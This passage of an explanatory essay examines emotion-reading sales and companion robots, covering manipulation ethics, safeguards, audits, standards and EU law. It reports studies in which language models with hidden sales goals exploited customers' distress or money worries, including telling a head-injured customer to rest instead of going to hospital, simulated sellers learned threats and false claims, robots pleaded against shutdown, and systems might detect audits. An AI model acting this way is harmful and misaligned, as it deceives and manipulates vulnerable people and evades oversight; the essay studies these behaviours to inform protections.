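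Constant measurement adds to this. A customer can see a clerk looking at her and guess what he has noticed, but she can't see a robot's score for her discouragement, and she has no comparable information about the robot. This is true even if the robot reads feelings no better than a clerk does, and it may well read them worse. Susser and colleagues give the example of internal Facebook documents, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, that described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

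The last difference is that the robot feels no pity or shame. A clerk on commission may find it hard to sell credit to someone in tears, and this reluctance protects some customers even when the shop's rules don't. Bendel and Alves note that robots have no conscience, which shifts the question to the conscience of the people responsible for them. But those people may never meet the customer, and a manager who sees only that sales rose by 9% won't feel the clerk's reluctance.

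Robots lack the sympathy that can restrain a human clerk, but this difference is easy to exaggerate. Human sympathy is unreliable, and some sales staff have very little of it. A company could program its robot to stop selling whenever a customer seems distressed, and the robot, which has no greed, would never break that rule to earn a bonus. However, the company would have to design a restraint that some clerks have naturally. Memory and measurement are stronger grounds for judging robots more strictly, since they make it easier to exploit a particular person's weakness without that person noticing.

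### Influence for a person's own good

Many people who build social robots want to use the same abilities to help. The ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin have discussed whether companion robots should nudge their owners towards behaving more justly. Less ambitious examples include getting a patient to walk after a hip operation or take an unpleasant medicine. Babel and colleagues suggest that telling a chemotherapy patient "I'll be very upset if you don't" might be acceptable in an extreme case, if the patient had agreed to such tactics beforehand.

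The argument for letting robots manipulate people for their own good is that inertia, advertising and tiredness already influence people's choices, and a robot that countered these influences could leave them healthier. Sunstein imagines a manipulator like an ideal parent, who cares only about the person's welfare, knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake. Anyone who judges actions purely by their effect on welfare should welcome such a manipulator, unless people hate being manipulated so much that it cancels out the benefit.

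Susser and colleagues would still see a harm, because they think manipulation damages the process of deciding even if the decision turns out well. Someone who has struggled with a bad habit for years and suddenly finds it gone may be glad, but also confused about why it went. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm, for example when someone's life is in immediate danger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to be supporting her autonomy, but an honest way of doing so would have been better. The same objection would apply to a care robot that manipulated the patient into getting out of bed when it could have persuaded them by explaining what happens to muscles after a week without exercise.

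Real robots also fall far short of the ideal parent. Sunstein, drawing on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, argues that people usually know more about their own circumstances, tastes and values than any outsider does. Emotion recognition provides only a little of that knowledge. It may show that the hip patient is miserable this morning, but not whether he would rather recover quickly or spend the day in peace with his daughter. A company that decides for him relies on a general idea of what patients want.

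The robot may also serve its maker's interests. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, an overview of research on values in human-robot interaction, lists a common worry that robots will promote products or behaviour that benefit their makers. A fitness robot that cheers its owner up and gets her exercising may also be designed to keep her paying for a monthly subscription, and she would find it hard to tell which of its kind remarks served which purpose.

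The most obvious way to settle what is good for someone is to ask them. Sunstein gives the example of an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. The hip patient could similarly ask his robot to nag him. But on a bad morning he may tell it to leave him alone, and someone then has to decide which instruction counts. Letting him change his mind about a walk down the corridor is safer than letting him change it about a medicine he needs to survive, so a single rule is unlikely to suit every use.

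People with dementia can't always give this kind of consent. Sunstein thinks the objection to manipulating them is weaker, as it is with young children, and that carers take some manipulation for granted. He adds that their autonomy and dignity still limit what carers may do. Coaxing a frightened woman into the bath is easier to defend than coaxing her into a purchase, because the bath clearly benefits her and the carer gains nothing from deceiving her.

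### What the British public thinks

The most detailed evidence on public attitudes comes from the United Kingdom. In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024) began with ten focus groups of 46 people in total, including older and younger adults, disabled people and people from ethnic minorities. Because few people know much about emotion recognition, the researchers used fictional scenarios about everyday life to help participants discuss it.

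Participants repeatedly raised concerns about manipulation through social media and through toys that respond to a child's face and voice. In both cases, they worried that technology could secretly exploit people's weaknesses, which is close to how Susser and colleagues define manipulation. With social media, they also feared that software could use people's emotions to spread false information and conspiracy theories, and that people's ability to think rationally could be damaged.

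The researchers then surveyed 2,068 adults chosen to represent the UK population. They asked about ten uses of the technology, two of which concerned manipulation, and offered both positive and negative statements to avoid steering people towards alarm. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and through toys.

These answers apply more to the companion robots that companies sell for children than to a robot in a laptop shop, since neither of the two questions about manipulation concerned shops. Toys still matter here because a child is less likely than an adult to recognise a toy's plea as a sales tactic. A plea that an adult owner could recognise as one might therefore be hidden influence when the toy addresses it to her six-year-old.

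## Safeguards in the design and operation of the robot

Designers can add safeguards at any stage of the robot's operation, from when the camera starts recording to weeks after a sale. Most safeguards have some drawback for the shop, and many can fail without the customer noticing.

### Limiting what the robot senses

The simplest protection is to have the robot read people's emotions only if they have agreed. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) argues that companies should collect emotional data only from people who explicitly opt in. This would make the technology much less valuable to a shop. If one shopper in four agreed, and those who agreed were like the rest, the invented laptop shop would gain two extra sales per 1,000 shoppers instead of eight.

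Real consent is hard to get in a shop, because the camera may record people before they reach the sign that explains it. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) adds that robots can monitor bystanders who never agreed, and that nursing home patients may not understand enough to give informed consent. In interviews for *Is it always watching?* (2025), some people were uncomfortable with a home robot collecting their data but thought the collection was inevitable. They may tap "agree" without accepting what the robot does.

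An off switch lets people change their minds. It works best if it physically disconnects the camera and microphone, since software can keep them running despite a setting. The robot also must not protest when someone switches it off, since pleas like NAO's persuade some people to leave it on. But with its microphone disconnected, a home robot can't detect its owner's call for help after a fall.

If the robot processes recordings on the device, the company can't pool them with data from other homes or lose them in a breach of its servers. But a model small enough to run inside a robot may be less capable than one in a data centre. Local processing also doesn't limit how the robot uses its estimate of a person's emotions. The robot could detect sadness, recommend a more expensive laptop and delete the recording without sending any data to anyone.

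If the home robot in the earlier example had kept no record of emotions, it could not have learned that its owner says yes more often when her voice is low. But it would also have lacked the personal baseline that helps it read her correctly. As a compromise, the robot could store only her average pitch and how much it usually varies, without dates or links to her purchases. Deleting a record later is less effective because a policy already trained on it will keep using the pattern.

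The robot could also ask people what they want instead of inferring it. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, call this customisation, where the user chooses settings such as the robot's voice or how often it sends notifications. A customer could press a button marked "explain more slowly", so the robot would not need to estimate her mood. But choosing settings takes effort and puts people with less time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage.

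### Keeping emotion out of the sale

A shop could let its robot use emotion estimates to explain things more clearly, but not to choose a product, a price or when to make an offer. The rule would also have to cover any sympathy the robot shows during a sale. If the invented shop's robot gives everyone plain information instead, the number of buyers falls from 100 to 92 per 1,000 shoppers.

Shops would have a strong incentive to resist the rule. Suppose a chain has 20 shops, each with 100 shoppers a day, and makes $50 on every laptop. Following the rule would cost the chain about $290,000 a year, while competitors that ignored it would keep their extra sales.

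Removing the emotion detector would not be enough if a language model runs the conversation, because customers often say how they feel. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models as customer service assistants. Each model had hidden instructions to promote an option it would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen promoted it, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do so. In one case, the goal was for a customer with a head injury to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The model replied that, since the customer felt so overwhelmed, the best thing was to rest in a dark room and sleep it off.

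Vonschallen and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent knows to reduce manipulation. This works for a stored profile, but a sales assistant can't do its job without hearing what the customer has just said.

Another approach is to split the software so the part that recommends products never receives the emotion estimate. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested a similar split with simulated shoppers. A questioner asked each shopper about their preferences, and a separate recommender chose between two products without knowing which one had a sponsor. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. This rose to 70% when the questioner had instructions to ask about that product's main strength but not its rival's. Telling the questioner only that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product had no effect.

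A robot's emotion-reading software could influence a sale in the same way. It might ask a discouraged customer whether she would rather avoid a big bill today. She would answer honestly, and the recommender would suggest credit without receiving her emotion score.

### Changing the reward and withholding offers

If the robot learns from its sales, the company can also change the reward it learns from. In *EvoEmo* (2025), simulated sellers optimised for their own payoff learned to threaten price rises and make false claims about the product. Reducing the reward for each returned product would discourage sales that customers later regret, though how much would depend on the size of the penalty.

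Suppose sad customers return 40% of the laptops they buy after sympathy and 10% of those they buy after plain information. Sympathy leads 12% of them to buy, and information 6%. If a return only cancels the reward for the sale, the average rewards are

sympathy: 0.12 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.072

information: 0.06 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.054

The program would still learn to use sympathy. If each return costs it as much as two sales, the rewards become

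sympathy: 0.12 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.024

information: 0.06 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.048

Information now wins. With these figures, the penalty has to be worth more than about 1.4 sales to change what the robot does.

Returns also miss customers who regret a purchase but don't send it back. The shop could ask buyers a month later whether they would make the same choice again, though many wouldn't reply. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) examined sales conversations at a matchmaking service whose customers were parents under emotional pressure. Half of the conversations it labelled "golden" showed trust problems after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. Its scoring system caps the score of any conversation in which the seller overrides a refusal. A shop could cap its robot's reward in the same way, without waiting for returns.

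A shop could go further and bar its robot from making offers to anyone who seems distressed. This would protect some people when they are vulnerable, but it depends on the same imperfect detector. If the invented shop's robot sells nothing to customers it flags as sad and gives the rest plain information, 7.4% of shoppers buy. That is about 18 fewer sales per 1,000 shoppers than if everyone got plain information, so the shop loses more than twice as many sales under this rule as it does by ignoring emotion.

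Turning away customers who seem sad would also be unfair to some of them. A sad person may need a laptop for work tomorrow, and the robot might mistake the stiff face of someone with Parkinson's disease for sadness and turn them away on every visit. A milder rule would have the robot stop suggesting products but still answer questions and offer to fetch a human clerk.

### Limiting what the robot expresses

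Designers can forbid a robot to plead, make people feel guilty or claim to have feelings. These limits may do little to reduce the robot's appeal. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) had the robot Pepper teach residents of two retirement villages over eight sessions. Of the 14 people in the analysis, ten met both an emotional and an unemotional version of Pepper, and four met only the unemotional one. Showing emotion made no apparent difference to people's acceptance of Pepper or their attachment to it. The study was too small to rule out a real difference, and such limits might reduce the appeal of a companion robot more than that of a teaching robot.

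Banning the robot from using guilt or claiming to have feelings would not cover the most effective tactic in the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, which was hinting that there was "one more thing" to say. A safer rule would apply after any goodbye or refusal and limit the robot to one short, neutral reply.

Language models don't always follow such rules. Even Javo, which had extra training on shops' policies, failed part of a test on those policies. Separate software could check each reply before the robot speaks, though this would slow the conversation. The software would also have to check movements, because a filter for words would still let the robot lower its head and look hurt.

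Rules that developers tested on chatbots may also be too lenient for robots. Andriella and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to see personalised behaviour as intentional or caring when it comes from a physical robot, although the evidence is mixed on whether having a body increases trust.

### Telling people what they are dealing with

A shop can tell a customer that she is talking to a machine, that the machine estimates her emotions, or that it works for the seller. These disclosures have different effects, and researchers have tested some in experiments much more than others.

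The best-known experiment tested only the effect of telling people they were talking to a machine. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls about loan renewals to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. When customers weren't told, the chatbots sold as well as proficient human staff. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Telling them later reduced the loss of sales, but this is less useful to customers because they have already heard the pitch.

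This result is old, and it probably applies less to robots, whose bodies already show that they are machines. Attitudes may also have changed. In the 2026 trial, Javo introduced itself as AI and sold about as well as human chat staff, though the trial didn't compare it with a version that hid that it was AI.

People may pay little attention to who a robot serves. In *The robotic mentalist* (Finkel and Krämer, 2022), 200 people, mostly students, asked Pepper to recommend a gift voucher. Half learned that a company selling vouchers supported the robot, which recommended only that company's vouchers. The others learned that a student project supported it, and it recommended vouchers from several companies. The sponsor's logo stayed on Pepper's screen throughout.

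The two groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the robot or in their intention to buy. Most participants remembered what kind of organisation was behind the robot, yet 84% said that the robot had decided which vouchers to show them. Finkel and Krämer also told some participants that Pepper could understand other people's thoughts. This made the robot seem more empathetic but no more credible, and it didn't make people clearly warier when a company was behind the robot. The company's interest may have been easy to forget in a laboratory with nothing to buy, and customers might think about it more in the company's own shop.

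*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure with a more realistic choice. Participants picked an e-book to receive, and the researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored". When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot had instructions to promote them.

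When the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, 5.7 points fewer than without the warning and labels. That drop could be due to chance, but the data would also fit a drop of about 12 points. The warned and unwarned groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. Despite the labels, the chatbot kept praising the sponsored books and raising doubts about the others, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it raised more of those doubts.

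Warning people during the conversation may work better than briefing them beforehand. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate program that monitors a chat and alerts the user when the chatbot does something manipulative, such as favouring a brand. In an experiment with 150 people, those who got no warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those warned during the chat followed 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning had a clear effect. The warnings helped even though 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves.

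In a shop, that warning would have to come from something the seller doesn't control, perhaps an app on the customer's phone. The app would need to listen to the conversation, which puts another microphone in the room.

No participants in these experiments were told that software was estimating their emotions. The experiments therefore do not show whether a sign announcing emotion recognition would protect customers, drive them away or make no difference.

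### After the sale

A cooling-off period lets customers cancel a purchase after their mood has passed. It suits the case of the robot that consoles a man and sells him a more expensive laptop, because he may feel differently the next morning. The shop pays for returns, but the customer has to make the effort to cancel.

Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points. Some people may have liked their book. But a customer who never learns what the robot did has even less reason to cancel. Delaying the payment might help more, so that the robot reserves the laptop and the shop charges her only if she confirms the next day.

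Logs help investigators work out why a robot made an offer. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. In a sales robot, it would need to record the robot's estimate of the customer's emotion, the available actions and the action the robot took. The language model's own explanation is weaker evidence because the model may justify a harmful reply, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

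Such a log conflicts with the rule against storing emotions. The data needed to prove that a shop exploited sad customers could also help the shop exploit them. One solution is to encrypt the log, leave out customers' names, give the key to an outside auditor and delete the log after a few months.

### An audit by emotional tone

A regulator can also test a robot without seeing its logs, by making the same request in different emotional tones and comparing the results. The procedure could look like this:

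1. Write a set of ordinary requests, such as asking for a laptop that can edit video for under $900.
2. Train several actors to make every request in a calm, a sad and an anxious voice, using the same words.
3. Send them to the shop in random order, without telling the staff.
4. Record the robot's questions, the products and prices it offers, any credit or discount, and what it does after a refusal.
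5. Have people who don't know which tone the actor used score the pressure in each transcript.
6. Compare the tones for the same actor and the same request.

The hardest part of testing how a system responds to emotion is changing only the emotion. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (Bardol, 2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4 in three tones, but the wording also changed the opinion in the question. The negative version of "Does coffee improve concentration?" was "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration." GPT-4 may have been responding to the user's doubt about coffee rather than to a mood.

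*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) controlled this better. Simulated users told six models about risky plans, such as quitting a job to write full time with six months' savings. Some users gave only the facts, while others gave the same facts in the same number of messages but also expressed loneliness or desperation. Support for the plans rose from 18.6 to 31.5 out of 100 when users expressed emotion, and the increase was significant in every model except Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round of data, technical faults had left some replies cut off or blank, which made two leading models look unaffected. An auditor should therefore check that every conversation is complete before comparing scores.

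A difference between tones doesn't prove that the sales goal caused it. Jiang and colleagues deal with this by also testing each model without a commercial goal. Suppose a robot with a sales target mentions credit in 50% of sad visits and 20% of calm ones, while the same robot with no target does so in 20% and 15%. The effect of targeting is then

(50 − 20) − (20 − 15) = 25 percentage points

Jiang and colleagues used this method on nine openly available models and found that simply instructing them to promote an option increased their exploitation of distressed customers by 6.7 percentage points relative to calm ones. For customers short of money, the figure was 10.4 percentage points. Rewarding the models with points for each success raised these figures to 11.6 and 15.8. A regulator would need the company's cooperation to switch the goal off in a real robot. Mystery shoppers can measure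 only the difference in how the robot treats sad and calm customers.

The audit needs far fewer visits than a sales trial because it measures what the robot does, not whether people buy. If the invented shop's robot sympathises with 80% of people who sound sad and 10% of those who don't, a dozen visits in each tone would very probably reveal the difference. Price differences might be subtler and take more visits to detect. Testing the software directly costs even less. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports that 5,600 requests to AI models for financial advice cost $10.52 in total. A regulator could run thousands of recorded voices through the robot's software, then visit a few shops to check that their robots behave the same way.

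The audit can still fail. Actors express emotion more clearly than most customers, so the robot may react to them more often. A company could also program its robots to recognise a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Checking only the final offer would miss one-sided questions. In a sample from Li's experiment, 20 recommendations followed such questions. An AI judge rated all of them consistent with the shoppers' answers, though five were clearly worse for the shopper.

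People also have trouble telling from a conversation whether a company told the assistant to apply pressure. Jiang and colleagues found that when models had instructions to hide their goal, two human reviewers correctly judged whether that goal was behind a reply only 56% and 66% of the time. They suggest that platforms require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants, so that an auditor could look them up.

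### Voluntary standards

Standards bodies have turned some of these ideas into guidance. BS 8611, first published by the British standards body BSI in 2016, guides designers on looking for ethical hazards in a robot the way engineers look for physical ones. The hazards it lists include deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot. In 2021 IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that sets out levels of explanation for groups such as users and accident investigators. IEEE's 2024 standard on "emulated empathy", IEEE 7014, is closest to this subject because it covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotion.

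These standards give careful companies a method to follow and give buyers something to ask for in a contract. But they are voluntary, and the companies that stand to gain most from manipulation have the least reason to adopt them. They also mostly concern how a company designs and documents its product, so a company could record the risk that sad customers will overspend, judge it acceptable and carry on selling.

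### A duty of loyalty

Any list of forbidden tactics will leave some out, so several legal scholars have proposed a broader obligation. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding sensitive personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woody Hartzog proposed in 2021 that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to people who trust them with their data, and should not use that data or design products against those people's best interests.

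A duty of loyalty would address a worry raised in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), in which people discussing robots for wellbeing asked who owned the robots and how users could know that a robot had "their best interests at heart". A companion robot with this duty could not time an offer for evenings when its owner felt low, even if no specific rule prohibited it. The duty is harder to apply to a shop robot, which people expect to sell the shop's products. A narrower version might let the robot promote those products but forbid it to use customers' emotions against them.

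Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to its users when its directors also have duties to shareholders and its profits depend on exploiting those users' data. For a care robot, it may also be unclear whether the company owes loyalty to the patient, the staff who set the robot's tasks or the relative who paid for it.

Jiang and colleagues' method suggests a way to test for loyalty. They asked each model for its recommendation 20 times before giving it the company's goal, and a loyal adviser would recommend the same thing afterwards. GPT-6.1-sol came close, promoting the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies whatever its instructions, while three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when simply instructed to. Developers can therefore build models that resist a seller's instructions, but a shop that wants more sales can choose a model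 for its robot that follows them more readily.

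## What the law forbids and requires

Suppose a man mentions to a shop robot that he has had a terrible week, and its software classifies him as sad from his face and voice. The robot consoles him, then recommends a €1,200 laptop instead of the €900 one he asked about. Everything it tells him about the two laptops is true.

Lawyers have to apply laws about AI, consumers, personal data and chatbots to sales by robots that read emotions and adapt to persuade, because legislators did not write those laws for such sales. The same sale can be lawful under one of these laws and unlawful under another.

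### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices outright, and the first bans have applied since February 2025. To use the ban on manipulation against the shop, a regulator would have to show four things:

1. The robot used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique appreciably impaired the customer's ability to make an informed decision.
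3. He therefore made a decision he would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm to him or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

The shop's sales records could help prove the third point. In the earlier invented figures, sympathy doubled the share of sad customers who bought a laptop, so about half of those buyers would otherwise have left without one. The records can't show whether a particular man was one of them. The second point is harder to prove, because he knew both prices and could have said no.

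The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can't avoid it just by showing that its robot learned the tactic from sales data. Some philosophical definitions of manipulation, by contrast, require intent. The company could still argue that a learned habit of sympathising is not a "purposefully" manipulative technique.

The biggest obstacle to applying the ban is showing significant harm, because the man paid €300 more but got a better laptop. According to the news site ThePrint, the European Commission regards the ban as covering AI-enabled dark patterns designed to manipulate users into substantial financial commitments. A three-year credit agreement that he can't afford might qualify, but a €300 upgrade probably doesn't.

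Harm to a group also counts under the Act. In the invented chain of 20 shops described earlier, about 38 sad customers a day would buy after a robot sympathised with them. If each spent €300 more than they otherwise would have, the extra spending would total about €4.2 million a year. It is unclear whether a regulator could add up losses that are each too small to be significant.

A separate ban, with the same threshold of significant harm, covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Ordinary sadness doesn't qualify, but severe depression might count as a disability, and a customer who says he has just lost his job may be in such an economic situation. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested used customers' money worries as well as their distress, so a robot using such a model could break the law with one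 customer and not with the next.

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are meant to help companies and regulators apply the bans, but they are not legally binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

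The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It kept both of these bans and added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The new bans cover AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so they don't affect the shop.

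### Reading emotions under the AI Act

The AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover customers. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports the Commission's example that, under the ban, a call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its employees' anger.

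A shop is also a workplace, and the robot's camera captures clerks as well as customers. If the software scores the clerks' faces, the shop is probably breaking the ban. It could avoid this by having the robot analyse only the person talking to it, but clerks talk to robots too, as they did in the Japanese bakery.

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system more narrowly than everyday usage does. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the definition covers only systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data about someone's body or behaviour, such as a facial image. Software that judges from a customer's face whether he is about to buy would therefore count. But physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act. A shop might rename its "discouraged" category "tired" and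 claim that the rules no longer apply, even if the robot behaved as before. A regulator would presumably look at what the software detects and ignore the name.

The words a person uses don't seem to be biometric data. NAO's software in the Turin experiment used only words, so it probably falls outside the definition of an emotion recognition system, but Misty's face analysis falls within it. Lewis Silkin lists a person's way of typing among the Commission's examples, so an online assistant that measures typing rhythm may be an emotion recognition system, while one that relies on the words "never mind" probably isn't.

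This gap matters because shops may lose little by not using a camera. In one test described earlier, models recognised emotion almost as well from text as from video. A robot that estimated sadness from a transcript could steer the man to the same €1,200 laptop without triggering the Act's rules on emotion recognition. The ban on manipulation would still apply, because it doesn't depend on biometric data.

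If the robot does use his face or voice, the shop must tell him that an emotion recognition system is operating, at the latest when he is first exposed to it. The robot's maker must also ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not delay them, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

A clear sign at the entrance might be enough. The sign would not have to mention that the robot recommends more expensive laptops to people it classifies as sad. The Act also does not give customers a right to refuse, so someone who objects may have to shop elsewhere unless data protection law helps them.

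The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. Makers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. A company that advertises over 90% accuracy, as UBTECH does, would need documented tests to support that figure if it sold the system in the EU. The 2026 amendments postponed these obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

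### Unfair selling under existing consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is a more promising basis for a case against the shop. It covers any trader who targets consumers in the EU and applies before, during and after a sale, according to the explanatory text of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A regulator does not have to prove significant harm. Under the directive's general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of an honest trader and is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

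The directive also comes close to describing the sad customer's situation. When courts decide whether a practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The robot's record of his emotion score would be good evidence that the shop knew he was sad. If the program had learned to treat customers in "group B" differently and nobody had checked who they were, the shop could more easily deny knowing.

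A court would still have to find harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over consumers to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Kind words and a recommendation are an unusual form of pressure. The regulator could argue that the shop's power comes from information, because it has measured the consumer's mood and knows what sells to people in that mood.

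The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive gives the example of a trader who finds out that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions, in a case about a bank that sold insurance alongside loans. Both make it harder for a shop to argue that a reasonable adult would have seen through the robot's sympathy, though neither settles the question.

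Under the directive, some practices are always unfair, including telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless the consumer buys. A companion robot that says it will be lonely if its owner cancels makes a similar appeal, but this ban covers only the trader's job or livelihood, so a regulator would have to rely on the general rules. The directive also forbids advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, a ban that could cover some sales talk by a toy.

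EU law lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but not from ordinary purchases in a shop. If the man had bought the laptop on the retailer's website after the same conversation with a chatbot, he could return it without giving a reason. Because he bought it in the shop, he can do this only if the retailer allows it, although he can withdraw from a consumer credit agreement within 14 days. If the sale was unfair, he can also seek compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract, but he would first have to find out what the robot did.

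### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the robot records an identifiable person. The shop needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's, and must process the data fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act doesn't prohibit may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

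In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software that analysed recordings of customer service calls, estimated callers' emotions and helped decide whom to call back. The bank had not properly told customers about the analysis or weighed their interests against its own. Regulators could use the same reasoning against a shop that uses an emotion-reading robot, without having to show that the robot manipulated anyone.

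The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data about health and biometric data used to identify someone. Face or voice data that the robot analyses only for mood isn't necessarily in either group. But the Court of Justice has ruled that data that indirectly reveals protected information can also be sensitive. A label such as "sad" may reveal nothing about health, whereas months of recordings that suggest depression or Parkinson's disease probably do. A home robot is therefore more likely than a shop robot to need the owner's explicit consent.

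The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, notes in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that companies must inform people at the time they obtain the data. A sign inside the shop may therefore come too late.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In the same guidelines on online platforms, the EDPB does not rule out that a recommender system's choice of content could count if it has serious consequences. A laptop recommendation is unlikely to qualify, but an automatic refusal of credit could. Customers also have the right to object to profiling for direct marketing, but they can use it only if they know about the profiling.

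### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. Before it becomes law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading because the proposal also covers unfair practices in physical shops.

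The directive currently describes vulnerable consumers in terms of mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. The new text of Article 5(3), quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". When a practice targets vulnerable people, authorities can judge it by its effect on them instead of its effect on the average consumer.

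Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, arguing that exhaustion, distress, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. They differ over the word "gravity". A man whose wife died last week would probably qualify as vulnerable, but a man who has had a terrible week at work might not, even if the robot's tactic works equally well on both.

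Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.

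It is uncertain whether a robot's speech is part of an "online interface". Existing EU laws define the term as any software, including websites and apps, and the 2017 regulation on consumer enforcement adds that the software must give consumers access to the trader's goods or services. The program that runs a sales robot's conversation arguably does this, especially if a language model on a remote server writes the replies. The shop could argue that the man was standing in front of a machine and never went online. If lawmakers want the rule to cover him, they could say so in the definition. Otherwise, two identical conversations might fall under different rules because one took place on the retailer's website.

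The proposal also contains a blacklist of ten deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, mentions false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, while Domínguez de Olazábal mentions repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. A companion robot that pleaded every time its owner tried to cancel might fall under that last description, though one that pleaded only once might not. None of these examples describes a robot that consoles a sad man before recommending a more expensive laptop.

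The Commission could add practices to this digital part of the blacklist without a new law. Sibony and colleagues object that it could not update the rest of the list this way. If a robot's speech turned out not to count as an online interface, the Commission could not quickly blacklist a new sales trick used by robots.

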